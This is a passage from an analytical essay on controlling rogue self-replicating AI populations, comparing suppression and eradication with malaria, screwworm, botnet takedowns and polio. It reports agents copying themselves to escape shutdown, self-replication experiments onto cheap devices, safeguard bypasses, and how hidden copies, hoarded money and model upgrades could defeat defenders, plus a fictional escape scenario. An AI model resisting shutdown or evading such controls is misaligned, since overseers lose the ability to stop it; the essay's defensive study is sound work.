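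It is unknown whether a rogue AI would want to keep running. In the trials by Pan and colleagues, some agents responded to the prospect of a shutdown by copying themselves elsewhere, not by behaving better. A copy might also be indifferent to its own shutdown as long as other copies kept running. Defenders could then threaten the whole lineage, as the Boston police threatened whole gangs, but only if they could tell which lineage had carried out an attack. They would also have to check that a quiet copy was holding back and not preparing to act.

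A negotiated ending would face similar problems. A government can offer a separatist movement elections or amnesty, but nobody knows whether a rogue agent would demand anything people could safely grant, or whether its other copies would keep a bargain that one copy made.

Deterrence by denial means convincing an opponent that an attack will fail. It requires no promise of restraint, only that the agent gives up on goals it doesn't expect to achieve. Many of the Hugging Face agents joined the attack because they hoped to learn how to fool the test's scorer. If they had expected to learn nothing useful, they would have had less reason to join, however they felt about being shut down. But capable agents may keep trying where a person would give up, since another attempt takes them little effort.

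Deterrence works most dependably on the people around rogue agents. Criminals who release the agents, companies that knowingly rent them servers, and people who launder their money all have something to lose, and prosecutors already know how to threaten such people.

### How quickly an opponent rebuilds

Disruption works whatever the opponent wants or believes, as long as it destroys capacity faster than the opponent rebuilds it. Suppose each operation destroys half of a group's weapons and the group rebuilds at 3% a month. The group will regain its old strength in just under two years, so an operation every two years roughly holds it steady. If it rebuilds at 5% a month, the same schedule lets it grow by about 60% per cycle, and defenders would have to strike every 14 months to hold it steady.

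Rogue copies could rebuild much faster. If their number doubled every day, a sweep that removed 99% of them would set the population back by less than a week. Occasional operations like Israel's, which were years apart, would do little against them. Defenders would need something closer to persistent engagement, much of it automated, with access to machines in many countries.

Defenders may do better to attack resources that could take rogue agents longer to replace than copies of themselves. Spammers were slow to replace merchant accounts, and rogue agents might be similarly slow to replace money, trusted accounts at cloud companies or access to suitable GPUs. Nobody has measured how long replacing any of these would take, and defenders would need to know that to decide how often to strike.

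## What happens when control efforts lapse

Suppression has to continue for as long as the threat can return, but success makes it harder to sustain because people stop seeing the harm it prevents. Governments and donors move their money to problems they can see, and experienced staff leave. Eventually the threat spreads faster than defenders remove it, and it comes back among people who have forgotten how to protect themselves. Malaria has gone through this cycle dozens of times, and a cattle parasite called the New World screwworm is going through it now.

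### Malaria since the 1930s

In *Malaria resurgence* (2012), Cohen, Smith and colleagues searched the literature for places where malaria had kept rising for more than one season after a control program had reduced it. They found 75 such resurgences in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s. For 68 of them (91%), at least one report listed a weakened program as a cause. Most resurgences had several reported causes.

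| Reported cause | Resurgences (of 75) |
|---|---|
| Shortage of money or other resources | 37 |
| Complacency or poor execution | 32 |
| War or disaster disrupted the program | 17 |
| Officials deliberately stopped the program | 17 |
| Residents stopped cooperating | 7 |
| People or mosquitoes brought malaria in | 32 |
| Resistance to insecticides or drugs | 24 |

Sri Lanka had one of the worst malaria resurgences. Spraying houses with insecticide had cut cases from 2.8 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963. Officials then stopped spraying, as WHO's guidance recommended, although their surveillance was too weak to catch new outbreaks early. Cases rose from 150 in 1964 to 538,000 in 1969, doubling about every five months.

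Some donors withdrew from malaria programs because the programs had worked. In Thailand, they phased out aid in 1970, after the share of blood samples with malaria had fallen to 1.7%. Six years later, the share was 8.0%. Swaziland's program cut its staff from 36 to seven once people no longer saw malaria as a problem, and epidemics followed. In the highlands of western Kenya, the program had nearly eliminated the disease when the local government took over its funding. Spraying would have cost as much as the district's entire health budget, so it ended.

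When control stops, malaria climbs back to a baseline set by the climate, the housing and the places where mosquitoes breed, which spraying doesn't change. In Garki, Nigeria, a trial cut the share of people infected from about 50% to under 5%, but it returned to about 50% soon after the trial ended. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* says resurgence isn't inevitable if a program has also made lasting progress in controlling mosquitoes or improving access to treatment.

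The evidence on causes is thin. Only 45 of the 273 causal claims that Cohen and colleagues collected came with in-depth analysis, though weakened programs were also the cause given in 27 of those 45. Because the review covers only places where malaria came back, it cannot show how often programs lapse without a resurgence. Eliminating malaria completely does seem to help. Of 50 programs that had eliminated it from their territory, the review found a later resurgence in only four. Some of the 50 probably had less favorable conditions for malaria, but Taiwan, where conditions were favorable, has also kept it out.

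### How sterile flies removed the screwworm

The screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat living flesh. The female lays her eggs in a wound, even one as small as a tick bite. Infested animals often die if untreated. A 1935 government survey found more than 1.2 million infestations and 180,000 dead livestock in Texas alone (Potter 2026, *The Fall and Rise of Screwworm*). Ranchers had to check their animals at least every two days.

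In the 1950s the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) began to fight the screwworm fly by releasing sterile flies. Factories raise screwworms by the million and sterilize them with radiation, and planes drop them over infested areas. A wild female usually mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male, none of her eggs hatch.

Suppose an area has 1,000 wild insects of each sex, and each female that mates with a fertile male leaves five daughters and five sons. If planes release 9,000 sterile males per generation, only one female in ten finds a fertile mate, so the next generation has 500 females. Sterile males now outnumber wild ones by 18 to 1, and the following generations have about 130 females, then 10, then none. But if the area starts with 3,000 of each sex, a quarter of the females find fertile mates, and the next generation has 3,750 of each. With these numbers, releasing 9,000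 sterile males per generation eliminates any population below 2,250 of each sex, but a larger population grows despite the releases.

Rogue AI could present the same problem if defenders can handle only a fixed number of cases. Suppose investigators can shut down 100 copies a day and the population would otherwise grow by 10% a day. They will eventually eliminate a population of 900 copies, but a population of 1,100 will keep growing even if they continue to shut down 100 a day.

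The releases of sterile flies worked, and USDA declared the United States free of screwworm in 1966, except for Texas, which followed in 1982 after large outbreaks in the 1970s. The United States and its neighbors then pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America to the Darién Gap, a strip of jungle in eastern Panama. They did not try to remove it from South America. By Dowdle's definitions, this was elimination from a region, and it required permanent measures to prevent the fly's return.

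Guarding against the screwworm's return was cheap. From 2012, the United States spent about $20 million a year on field work and 20 million sterile flies a week from a plant in Panama, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026). Before that, it had spent about $28 million a year, for part of that time on two plants. The second plant, in Mexico, closed in 2012 because several governments thought they no longer needed the spare capacity. That May, a USDA scientist told Agricultural Research Magazine (2012) that past infestations would probably return if releases of sterile flies stopped for a couple of months.

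### How the barrier failed

Releases of sterile screwworm flies never stopped, but in 2022 inspectors found 621 cases in the barrier zone, the most since 2006. The Panamanian plant raised production to 24 million sterile flies a week. Monthly cases fell by 30% between August and September, but this may have been falsely reassuring, because by early 2023 the screwworm had spread beyond the zone.

No government has officially explained why. FactCheck.org's *Democrats’ and Republicans’ Screwworm Blame Spin* (2026) quotes entomologists who suspect a problem with the sterile flies. The plant had bred the same strain for 16 years, though entomologists recommend replacing a strain at least every eight. After many generations in the factory, the males may have become bad at competing for wild females. The plant ran basic checks on its flies but had no direct way to test how well they performed in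 the wild. The number of cattle in Darién had also doubled since 2006, and many ranchers there did not know how to treat wounds.

| Date | Where the screwworm was | Sterile flies per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Barrier zone in Panama | 20 to 24 million |
| Mid-2023 | Costa Rica | Expansion under way |
| March 2024 | Nicaragua | Expansion under way |
| November 2024 | Southern Mexico | 100 million |
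| June 2026 | Texas | 100 million, with a Mexican plant about to open |
| November 2026 | Most of Mexico and three US states | About 150 million |

The response to the screwworm was always too small for the area the fly had reached. Reuters' *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (2026) reports that the joint US-Panamanian commission decided in April 2023 to produce 100 million sterile flies a week, and that its plant took 19 months to reach that output. Mexico confirmed its first case that same month. The American campaign of the 1960s had used 500 million a week. David Taylor, an entomologist, told FactCheck.org that the fly's arrival in the United States was "inevitable" once it was in Nicaragua, because nobody could produce enough sterile flies.

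By mid-November 2026 the United States had recorded 139 cases of New World screwworm in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 53 of them that month, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (2026). Mexico had about 51,000. The parasite also infests people, with more than 2,850 cases in Mexico and Central America. The United States kept Mexican cattle out for more than 15 months and restricts animal movement in the affected areas.

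By May 2026, USDA had committed about $1 billion of emergency money, as much as the cost of running the old barrier for 50 years. Nearly three quarters of it is for a new plant in Texas, and USDA later agreed to pay another $250 million to open the plant by April 2027. The lower spending since 2012 had saved roughly $100 million. A second plant might not have prevented the breach if the strain was at fault, but it would have let defenders produce more flies sooner. Ending a small outbreak in Florida in 2016 cost only $3.2 million, because it stayed local and the Panamanian plant could supply enough flies.

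Democrats have blamed the Trump administration's budget cuts, and Republicans have blamed Biden's immigration policy. The experts FactCheck.org interviewed mostly rejected both explanations. Joseph Annelli, a former USDA emergency official, says "we are the victim of our success" and blames underinvestment over many administrations.

The screwworm case differs from most of the malaria cases because the defenders kept doing what they had always done. The sterile flies they released probably became less effective while the number of cattle grew. A program against rogue AI could fail in the same way if it kept running a detector that no longer worked on current agents, and its budget and activity reports would still look normal.

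### Emotet and Lumma

Criminal software has come back much faster, because people rebuilt it. Emotet was a botnet whose owners sold other criminals access to infected computers. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over its servers, and that April they used its own update system to delete the program from infected machines. This clean-up was far more thorough than Conficker's. But in November 2021, a botnet called TrickBot began installing a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled. Police had arrested two people in Ukraine, but others evidently still had the code.

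Lumma, a program that steals passwords and other data from infected computers, recovered within weeks of a takedown in May 2025. Microsoft and the US Justice Department led the operation, which seized or blocked about 2,300 of Lumma's internet domains. But the developer, who rents Lumma to other criminals, remained free and kept his code and many of his customers. By July, the security firm Trend Micro saw Lumma's activity return almost to its old level. Activity dropped again that autumn, after somebody published personal details of people said to run the business, and many customers switched to rival programs. The exposure may therefore have hurt Lumma more than the loss of its domains did, but victims benefited less because customers switched to rivals.

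A threat can also return after a long absence. The Retadup worm was spreading new malware in 2026, seven years after police seized its servers.

| Threat | Interruption | Time until return | What had survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumma | Domains seized | About two months | Developer, code and customers |
| Spam after McColo | Hosting cut off | Three to four months | Infected computers, operators and customers |
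| Emotet | Servers seized, program deleted | About ten months | Code, some operators and an allied botnet |
| Malaria in Sri Lanka | Spraying stopped | Five years to 538,000 cases | Mosquitoes and a few infected people |
| Screwworm | Barrier weakened | Three to four years to reach Texas | The South American population |

The times aren't strictly comparable, since some measure a full recovery and others a first reappearance. But among the three criminal operations, those that had more left intact returned faster. Lumma's developer mainly had to replace domains, while Emotet's operators had to build a new botnet and needed another gang's help. Mosquitoes and flies had to breed and travel, which took years even when almost no one was trying to stop them.

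A surviving copy of a rogue AI would contain the code and might have the skill to rebuild, like Lumma's developer, and it could multiply without customers or partners, like a fly. It would still have to replace any money, accounts and machines it had lost.

### How much warning defenders would get

The time until a threat returns also depends on how far control slips. A rogue population with a copying rate of 0.25 per day shrinks slowly at a removal rate of 0.26. If budget cuts lower the removal rate to 0.20, the population grows by about 5% a day, and 100 copies become 10,000 in about three months, as long as there are plenty of usable machines. If removal stops altogether, the same growth takes less than three weeks.

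Most governments need more than three months to pass a budget. Panama's fly plant took 19 months to expand even though everyone involved knew it was urgent, and changes of government in Mexico and the United States slowed the later response. A program against rogue AI would therefore need most of its emergency capacity in advance. Defenders could add computing power and automated tools quickly, but probably not trained investigators, agreements with cloud companies or legal authority to act.

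### What keeps a program going

Cohen and colleagues recommend continuing to suppress malaria until it could no longer spread even without control. That point might never come for rogue AI, because its weights can be stored. Even a reliable program is likely to falter over such a long time. If the chance of a serious lapse is 2% a year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is about 45%.

Childhood vaccination is the best precedent for keeping a program funded after the threat has become invisible. Many countries maintain high coverage against diseases that parents no longer see, because vaccination is a routine service with a permanent budget that doesn't depend on last year's cases. Some parents still stop vaccinating when a disease seems to be gone. Dutch water boards, which maintain flood defenses, levy their own taxes, so they don't compete for money every year with more visible problems.

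The screwworm program had a permanent organization and steady funding, which kept the barrier working for about 16 years. But it lacked spare capacity and a good test of whether its flies were still effective. USDA can transfer emergency money without waiting for Congress, but it used this power only after the barrier had failed. A better rule might release money automatically when cases pass an agreed level. The record number of cases in 2022 would have been an obvious trigger.

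Spam filtering has never lapsed in this way, probably because spammers test the filters constantly. If a provider neglected its filter, users would notice within hours and complain. A well-suppressed rogue population would not give defenders this kind of warning. Defenders could create one by regularly repeating the test with planted copies and publishing the results, which would reveal a decline in performance before real copies exploited it.

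Programs to control rogue AI could also rely on measures that companies have their own reasons to maintain. A cloud company wants to know who is using its GPUs even when nobody is worried about rogue AI, because it loses money to customers who don't pay. Software makers already patch flaws to stop human criminals. If measures like these kept R below 1 by themselves, new copies would die out even during a lapse in the dedicated program. The measures are less likely to be enough for household devices that no longer get updates.

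## Whether a suppressed population stays suppressed as models improve

Even a suppression program that never lapses can lose control if rogue AI gets better at spreading. The steady levels calculated earlier depend on fixed copying and removal rates, but AI models are improving quickly. If the reproduction number (R) starts at 0.8 and the copying rate rises by 3% a month while the removal rate stays the same, R passes 1 in the eighth month.

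The table applies this to the earlier example with two arrivals a day, a removal rate of 0.25 per day and a copying rate that starts at 0.20.

| Month | R | Average number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 54 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 98 |
| 9 | 1.04 | 300 |
| 12 | 1.14 | 3,000 |

After three months the average has risen by only 14 copies, about as much as the number varies by chance, so defenders might not notice. In the second half of the year the average grows thirtyfold. Doubling the removal rate once, at the start, would delay R passing 1 by almost two years but wouldn't prevent it. To keep R steady, defenders have to improve removal as fast as the copies improve.

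The 3% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. Some relevant abilities are improving much faster. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that models' time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing 21% a month, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. A model that can finish longer tasks won't necessarily copy itself proportionally faster. But Black and colleagues judged in RepliBench (2025) that none of the five leading models they tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, and a year later an open-weight model copied itself along a chain of rented machines in the Palisade experiment.

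### Upgrading to a newer model

Downloading a better model is probably the easiest way for a rogue population to improve. A rogue agent could keep its instructions and notes when it switched models, because the files are small. In OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents, the text files that define an agent take up only about 50 kilobytes, according to *Personality self replicators*. The agent's abilities would then rise with those of the best open-weight model it could run.

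That model is not far behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the lag at about three months on general benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) finds a longer lag in cybersecurity, the skill that matters more for breaking into machines.

Anthropic considers its Claude Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had similar abilities about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

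### Anthropic's household-device study

The newest open models mostly need expensive GPUs, so defenders have a limited number of places to search. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether rogue AI could do without such hardware. Both work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models.

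They first checked whether cheap devices could run a useful model. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter Google model across them. The model ran, but it produced only 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

Models small enough to run on a single cheap device are faster but much less capable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) gave a one-billion-parameter model a list of three devices it was allowed to control. The model tried to switch on a nonexistent garage light that wasn't on the list.

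Next, Zhou and Freeman tested whether a small model could get another model running on unfamiliar hardware. A small model with nine billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine hardware types.

Finally, they tested the whole sequence on eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. An agent started on one machine and had to find the others, get a working model running on each, and continue from there. Of the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, a large Chinese one, completed the sequence. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese account of the study. Smaller models completed individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

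GLM-5.2 installed a different model rather than copying itself, and that model, with eight billion parameters, probably could not have continued the spread alone. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports the objection that the experiment did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, also objected that the researchers had told the agents to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026) quotes him saying the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Zhou and Freeman themselves call the results an upper bound, as Saxton notes, and write that they do not yet have a full rogue replicator.

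Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He said that running a small model on cheap TV boxes is not a security crisis. That is a fair judgment of what the study demonstrated, but the study's warning rests mainly on how fast small models are improving.

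Zhou and Freeman project that if models with 30 billion parameters or fewer keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026. In early December it was too soon to judge the projection, and nobody appeared to have announced a small model that met it. The projection is plausible, since the model that copied itself along the chain in the Palisade experiment had only 27 billion parameters, although it ran on much better hardware.

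GLM-5.2 came out on June 13 (Lambert, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*). If the projection is right, small models trail large open ones by about six months on this test. Open models trail closed ones by another three to seven months, so an ability could pass from the best closed model to one that runs on a home computer in about a year.

### A large but weak population

A population on household devices would spread slowly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that making each copy would probably take a day or more, and Zhou and Freeman expect the population to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, a single copy would become about ten in ten days, compared with about 1,000 if it doubled every day. The slower growth would give defenders more time to respond, provided someone was looking for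 the copies.

 

Such a population would also have little computing power. A botnet called Kimwolf once infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes. If it took 15 devices to run one copy of a model, two million could run about 133,000 copies. But according to Stanciuc, the devices would together have only about as much computing power as 40 H100s, which are common data-center GPUs. At the rental prices in the Palisade experiment, a company could rent that much for $100 to $160 an hour.

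A population like this could survive for years and still be too weak for most ambitious projects. But it might not stay weak. Geo News reports that Anthropic also suggests such copies might find ways to reach processors in data centers.

### Learning and saving

Another experiment in the study shows how copies could improve without a new model. A small model trying to set up AI software on unfamiliar devices succeeded 45% of the time in the first generation. Each later generation received notes on what earlier ones had tried. According to 华尔街见闻, these later generations succeeded 61% to 84% of the time, with no change to the model's weights. Giving the small model access to a much stronger one for advice did not help, because the small model could not produce useful questions.

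If setup success limited the spread and everything else stayed the same, a rise in the success rate from 45% to 61% would lift an R of 0.8 to about 1.08, and a rise to 84% would lift it to about 1.5. Success cannot exceed 100%, which limits such gains, but one is enough to push a population close to the threshold over it.

Money could also build up while the number of copies stayed flat. If 40 copies each put $50 a week into a shared account that survived their removal, the population would have about $100,000 after a year. At $1 to $2 per GPU-hour, that would rent 6 to 12 GPUs for a year. Defenders who counted only running copies would miss this reserve.

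### Takedowns leave the best-hidden copies

A population can also become harder to suppress even if no copy learns anything. Suppose defenders face 1,000 copies, of which 990 are conspicuous and have an R of 0.7. The other ten hide better and have an R of 1.1. After 13 generations, only about 44 copies remain, and the defenders could report a 96% reduction. But most of the survivors are well hidden, and the population is about to grow again. By the 49th generation it is back above 1,000, and nearly all the copies are well hidden. If a generation lasts four days, the decline takes about seven weeks, and the population recovers to its original size about six and a half months after the start.

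Cadotte shows that selection can also push authorized agents past a safety limit, which would increase the inflow of rogue copies. Suppose developers require that on average no more than 1% of new agents escape authorization. The rate is 0.5% for 99% of the agents and 5% for the other 1%, so the average is well below the limit. If the riskier kind leaves 10% more successors per generation, it makes up more than a ninth of the population after 27 generations, and the average passes 1% even though each kind of agent still behaves as it did when the developers tested it.

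In a small population, the riskier kind may also disappear by chance before it becomes common. Cadotte's result therefore shows an effect that selection can have but may not have in every population. The effect also requires that differences between agents pass to their successors.

### When restraint prevents resistance

Doctors face the same problem with drugs. An antibiotic kills the bacteria it works on and leaves resistant ones to multiply, and chemotherapy can do the same with cancer cells. In 2009 Robert Gatenby and colleagues proposed adaptive therapy, which deliberately leaves some treatable cancer cells alive. Resistant cells often grow more slowly than treatable ones without the drug, because resistance uses energy. If doctors give just enough of the drug to keep the tumor stable, the treatable cells can compete with the resistant ones for space and nutrients.

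In the original mouse experiments, high doses shrank tumors that later grew back, while adaptive doses kept tumors stable for longer. Researchers later tried a version on men with advanced prostate cancer, who stopped taking a drug when a blood marker of the disease had fallen by half and started again when the marker returned to its original level. Their cancer took longer to progress than that of comparable patients on continuous treatment, and they used less of the drug. But the trial was small and not randomized, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the result.

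HIV treatment supports the opposite strategy of heavy suppression. The virus usually became resistant when doctors gave one drug at a time, whereas combinations can suppress it for decades. To escape a combination, the virus needs several mutations, and it has few chances to acquire them because it hardly multiplies during treatment. Heavy suppression therefore works better when resistance has not yet arisen and would require several changes at once, while restraint can help when resistant variants already exist and susceptible ones hold them back.

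Adaptive therapy is a weak argument for tolerating rogue AI. Rogue copies would rarely hold each other back at the low levels that suppression aims for. If there are 100,000 usable machines and well-hidden copies have an R of 1.1, other copies would have to occupy about 9,000 machines before the hidden ones stopped growing, and leaving that many running would hardly count as suppression. Any copy that defenders spared might also discover a trick and teach it to the rest.

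The lesson from HIV applies better. Suppose defenders have three detection methods, each of which misses one copy in a thousand. If they use one method against 10,000 copies, about ten survive. If those multiply before defenders try the second method, the whole population can evade the first. Used together, the three methods would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing any of the original copies. That estimate assumes the methods fail independently, but a copy that evades one may also be good at evading the others.

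### Why rogue agents might weaken with time

Suppression may instead get easier as models improve. Rogue agents would compete with a growing number of authorized ones, whose owners have better models and far more computing power. An agent that could earn enough to keep running or break into companies in 2026 might be unable to do either in 2028. Rogue agents also leave more traces as they multiply or do more work.

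Defenders get access to the strongest models first. If open models stay three to seven months behind and time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, defenders' models can handle tasks roughly two to four times as long as those of rogue agents on open models. Before releasing Mythos Preview more widely, Anthropic gave it to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

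That head start protects only systems whose owners install the fixes. Conficker infected millions of computers through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched, and many cheap devices never get updates. A rogue agent that can run on machines nobody maintains doesn't need to keep up with the best defenders.

Computing power may also become harder for rogue AI to get. Governments could require cloud companies to verify their customers, and chip makers could build in controls that prevent unauthorized use. The size of AI models is another obstacle to their spread. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that security experts think moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious.

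Smaller models avoid much of that problem, but they would still send gigabytes between household devices that do not normally communicate. Stanciuc reports that internet providers could detect such transfers and quarantine the devices. A copy that downloaded its weights from a public hub would be harder to spot this way, since a TV box receives gigabytes whenever somebody streams a film.

The argument that old agents fall behind is strongest for a lineage that cannot upgrade. A rogue AI running on stolen closed weights might not find an open model as good as its own. It might also avoid switching because a different model could refuse its instructions or pursue other goals. But some less cautious copies would probably switch anyway, and selection would favor those whose upgrades worked.

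Falling behind would reduce some dangers more than others. An agent's success at fraud, competing for paid work or attacking well-defended companies depends on how capable it is compared with its opponents. Success at designing a dangerous pathogen depends more on absolute ability, since biology does not get harder as defenders' models improve. A rogue population that improves more slowly than defenders' models could therefore become more able to cause a catastrophe, even while its other harms decline.

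The escape hazard is the chance per year that a suppressed population breaks out. It could also fall in data centers, where owners can adopt better tools quickly, while rising among household devices, where rogue copies might improve while the devices' defenses stay the same.

### Suppression in the Rogue Replication scenario

*Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, depicts suppression during rapid AI progress. In the story, people release the first rogue AIs in mid-2026, after a developer publishes the weights of a capable model. By November there are about 100,000. Eliminating them would require shutting down most data centers, which would cost too much, so governments and the leading AI companies go after the most harmful ones first.

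This partly works. Only 3% of the rogue AIs pursue destructive goals, while 70% concentrate on making money. But the destructive share never reaches zero, because other rogue AIs keep changing their goals. The total number of rogue AIs also keeps rising, to about a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of the year. If the destructive share stayed at 3%, the number of destructive AIs would rise from 3,000 to about 50,000, and this increase would not show up if defenders reported only the share.

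The rogue population in the story keeps up as models improve, although its older agents fall behind. In early 2027 a much stronger model leaks, and within about a month it replaces most of the existing rogue AIs. It also gets around most of the obstacles governments had designed for weaker models, including identity checks at cloud companies. Later, an even more capable AI escapes from its developer. The United States and China respond by developing secure hardware to cut rogue AIs off from computing power, and eventually negotiate a settlement with the escaped AI's successor.

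The scenario's numbers are guesses, and its first date has already passed without any known self-sustaining rogue population. But its account of how suppression could fail does not depend on those dates. In the scenario, the defenders keep removing harmful agents but lose ground because a stronger model arrives before they have prepared for it.

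## How to choose between the two goals

Suppression usually costs less per year than eradication, but defenders must pay for it every year. Eradication costs more at first but nothing afterward if it works completely. The choice depends on how those costs compare, whether every country would cooperate, and what the surviving copies might do if defenders lost control of them.

### Paying once or paying every year

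Scott Barrett, in *Eradication versus control* (2004), treats eradication as an investment whose return is the money people no longer spend on control. The smallpox eradication campaign cost foreign donors about $100 million, and the world gained about $1.35 billion a year. At 3% interest, a permanent gain of that size is worth $45 billion (the yearly amount divided by the interest rate), or 450 times what the donors spent. Affected countries paid about two thirds of the full cost, so the gain was worth about 150 times the total spending.

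The same calculation works for rogue AI, though all the inputs have to be invented. If suppression costs $2 billion a year and the interest rate is 4%, paying for it forever costs the equivalent of $50 billion today. A campaign certain to eradicate rogue AI would be worth up to that much. One with a 50% chance of success would be worth up to $25 billion, if failure left defenders no worse off.

| Assumption | Most that a 50% chance is worth |
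|---|---|
| All spending ends at once if the campaign succeeds | $25 billion |
| Success takes ten years, and suppression continues until then | $17 billion |
| Guarding against return costs $0.5 billion a year | $19 billion |
| Guarding against return costs $1.5 billion a year | $6 billion |
| Each year there is a 10% chance that rogue AI returns for good | $7 billion |

The last three rows are the realistic ones as long as people can start new copies from stored weights. Most of the return on eradicating smallpox came from being able to stop vaccinating, and defenders against rogue AI might never be able to stop their work.

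Barrett and Hoel (2007), in *Optimal Disease Eradication*, use this kind of reasoning to derive a rule. If eradication is feasible, the best policy is either eradication or a low level of control, never a permanently high level. A country that vaccinates almost enough people to eradicate a disease spends nearly as much each year as it would on an eradication effort, and vaccinating slightly more people would let it stop spending.

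The rule would count against spending heavily to hold rogue AI at a very low level, but only if eradication is feasible. If new copies keep arriving, extra effort cannot end the spending, and expensive permanent suppression may be the best policy available. *Towards the endgame and beyond* gives a more general test, which is to minimize the combined cost of the disease and the measures against it. By that test, elimination is not always best. The same article warns that data rarely show how the cost of control rises with its intensity, and no such data exist for rogue AI.

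Barrett also points out that eradication can be worth attempting when a disease first emerges but not later, because a campaign has fewer people to protect at the start. He had in mind SARS, which was new in 2003. An escaped AI would offer a similar early opportunity, and even a poor chance of success would justify a cheap attempt. With the figures above and a 10% yearly chance that the AI returns, success is worth about $14 billion, so defenders should spend $10 million on a one-in-a-thousand chance of removing every copy.

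### The last cases and the last country

The cost of eradication does not fall in proportion to the number of cases. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* (González-Silva and Rabinovich, 2021) puts the original estimate for polio at $155 million for 1989 to 2000. The budget for 2019 to 2023 was $4.2 billion, or $840 million a year, while wild polio paralyzed an average of 73 children a year. The program later raised its funding request through 2029 from $4.8 billion to $6.9 billion, according to Health Policy Watch's *Polio Eradication Imperiled by $2.3 Billion Funding Gap*.

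Dividing this money by the number of remaining cases would be misleading, because much of it prevents cases that would otherwise occur. The end of a campaign is expensive because vaccinators have to reach nearly every child in a large area whether the virus is infecting ten people there or ten thousand. Searching a million computers would likewise cost about the same whether they held ten rogue copies or ten thousand, so with only ten, each copy found would cost about a thousand times as much.

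Eradication also has to succeed everywhere. Barrett writes that the outcome depends on the place with the least favorable conditions, which he thought might be Kano, Nigeria, for polio in 2004. If 20 countries each have an independent 95% chance of clearing their territory, the chance that all of them succeed is 36%.

Some countries may not want to pursue eradication. Barrett distinguishes two situations in which countries' incentives can block it. In the first, each country gains from eliminating the disease once all the others have, so countries only need assurance that the rest will act. In the second, the last country loses by eliminating the disease, even though the world would gain overall. Others then have to pay that country or force it to act, and WHO has no power to punish countries that refuse. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* concludes that eradication will generally require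 strong international institutions.

Paying for eradication abroad can work, because rich countries gain so much from it. By Barrett's figures, smallpox eradication was worth about $5 billion to the United States alone, 50 times all the foreign aid the campaign received. Yet the campaign was always short of money. Barrett suggests that donors hoped others would contribute and that no domestic group gained enough to lobby hard for funding.

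The last country with rogue AI might be one whose data centers earn money from the copies, or whose government hopes to use them against a rival. It might also refuse to let foreign investigators search its networks. Suppression can tolerate a few such countries, but it has a milder version of the same problem. When one country controls a disease well, its neighbors import fewer cases and have less reason to spend money on control, so together they tend to do too little.

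### The polio dispute

Experts have argued openly about whether to give up on eradicating polio. In *Is polio eradication realistic?*, Arita, Nakane and Fenner (2006) recommended switching to control. People took their view seriously because Isao Arita and Frank Fenner had helped lead the smallpox campaign. The polio program was already six years past its deadline, and 16 countries had reported 1,948 cases in 2005.

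The Communication Initiative's *Is Polio Eradication Realistic?* summarizes their reasons. Besides the hidden infections and the outbreaks caused by the vaccine, they cited politics. Northern Nigeria had suspended vaccination in 2003 and 2004 because of a mistaken belief that the vaccine was unsafe. They also thought enthusiasm for an eradication campaign could not last more than 10 to 15 years. Foreign aid had reached $4 billion. Poor countries had to divert their own health workers to use it, while only about half the children in sub-Saharan Africa were getting routine vaccines against measles and other diseases.

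Arita and colleagues proposed continuing the emergency effort until there were fewer than 500 cases a year in fewer than ten countries. Polio vaccination would then become part of ordinary immunization, with an international stockpile of vaccine for outbreaks.

Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens answered with a model in *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis* (2007). It compared two ways of controlling polio for 20 years:

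| Policy | Cost over 20 years, discounted | Paralyzed people per year |
|---|---|---|
| Routine vaccination only | More than $3.5 billion | About 200,000 |
| Control that keeps cases low | About $10 billion | About 1,500 |

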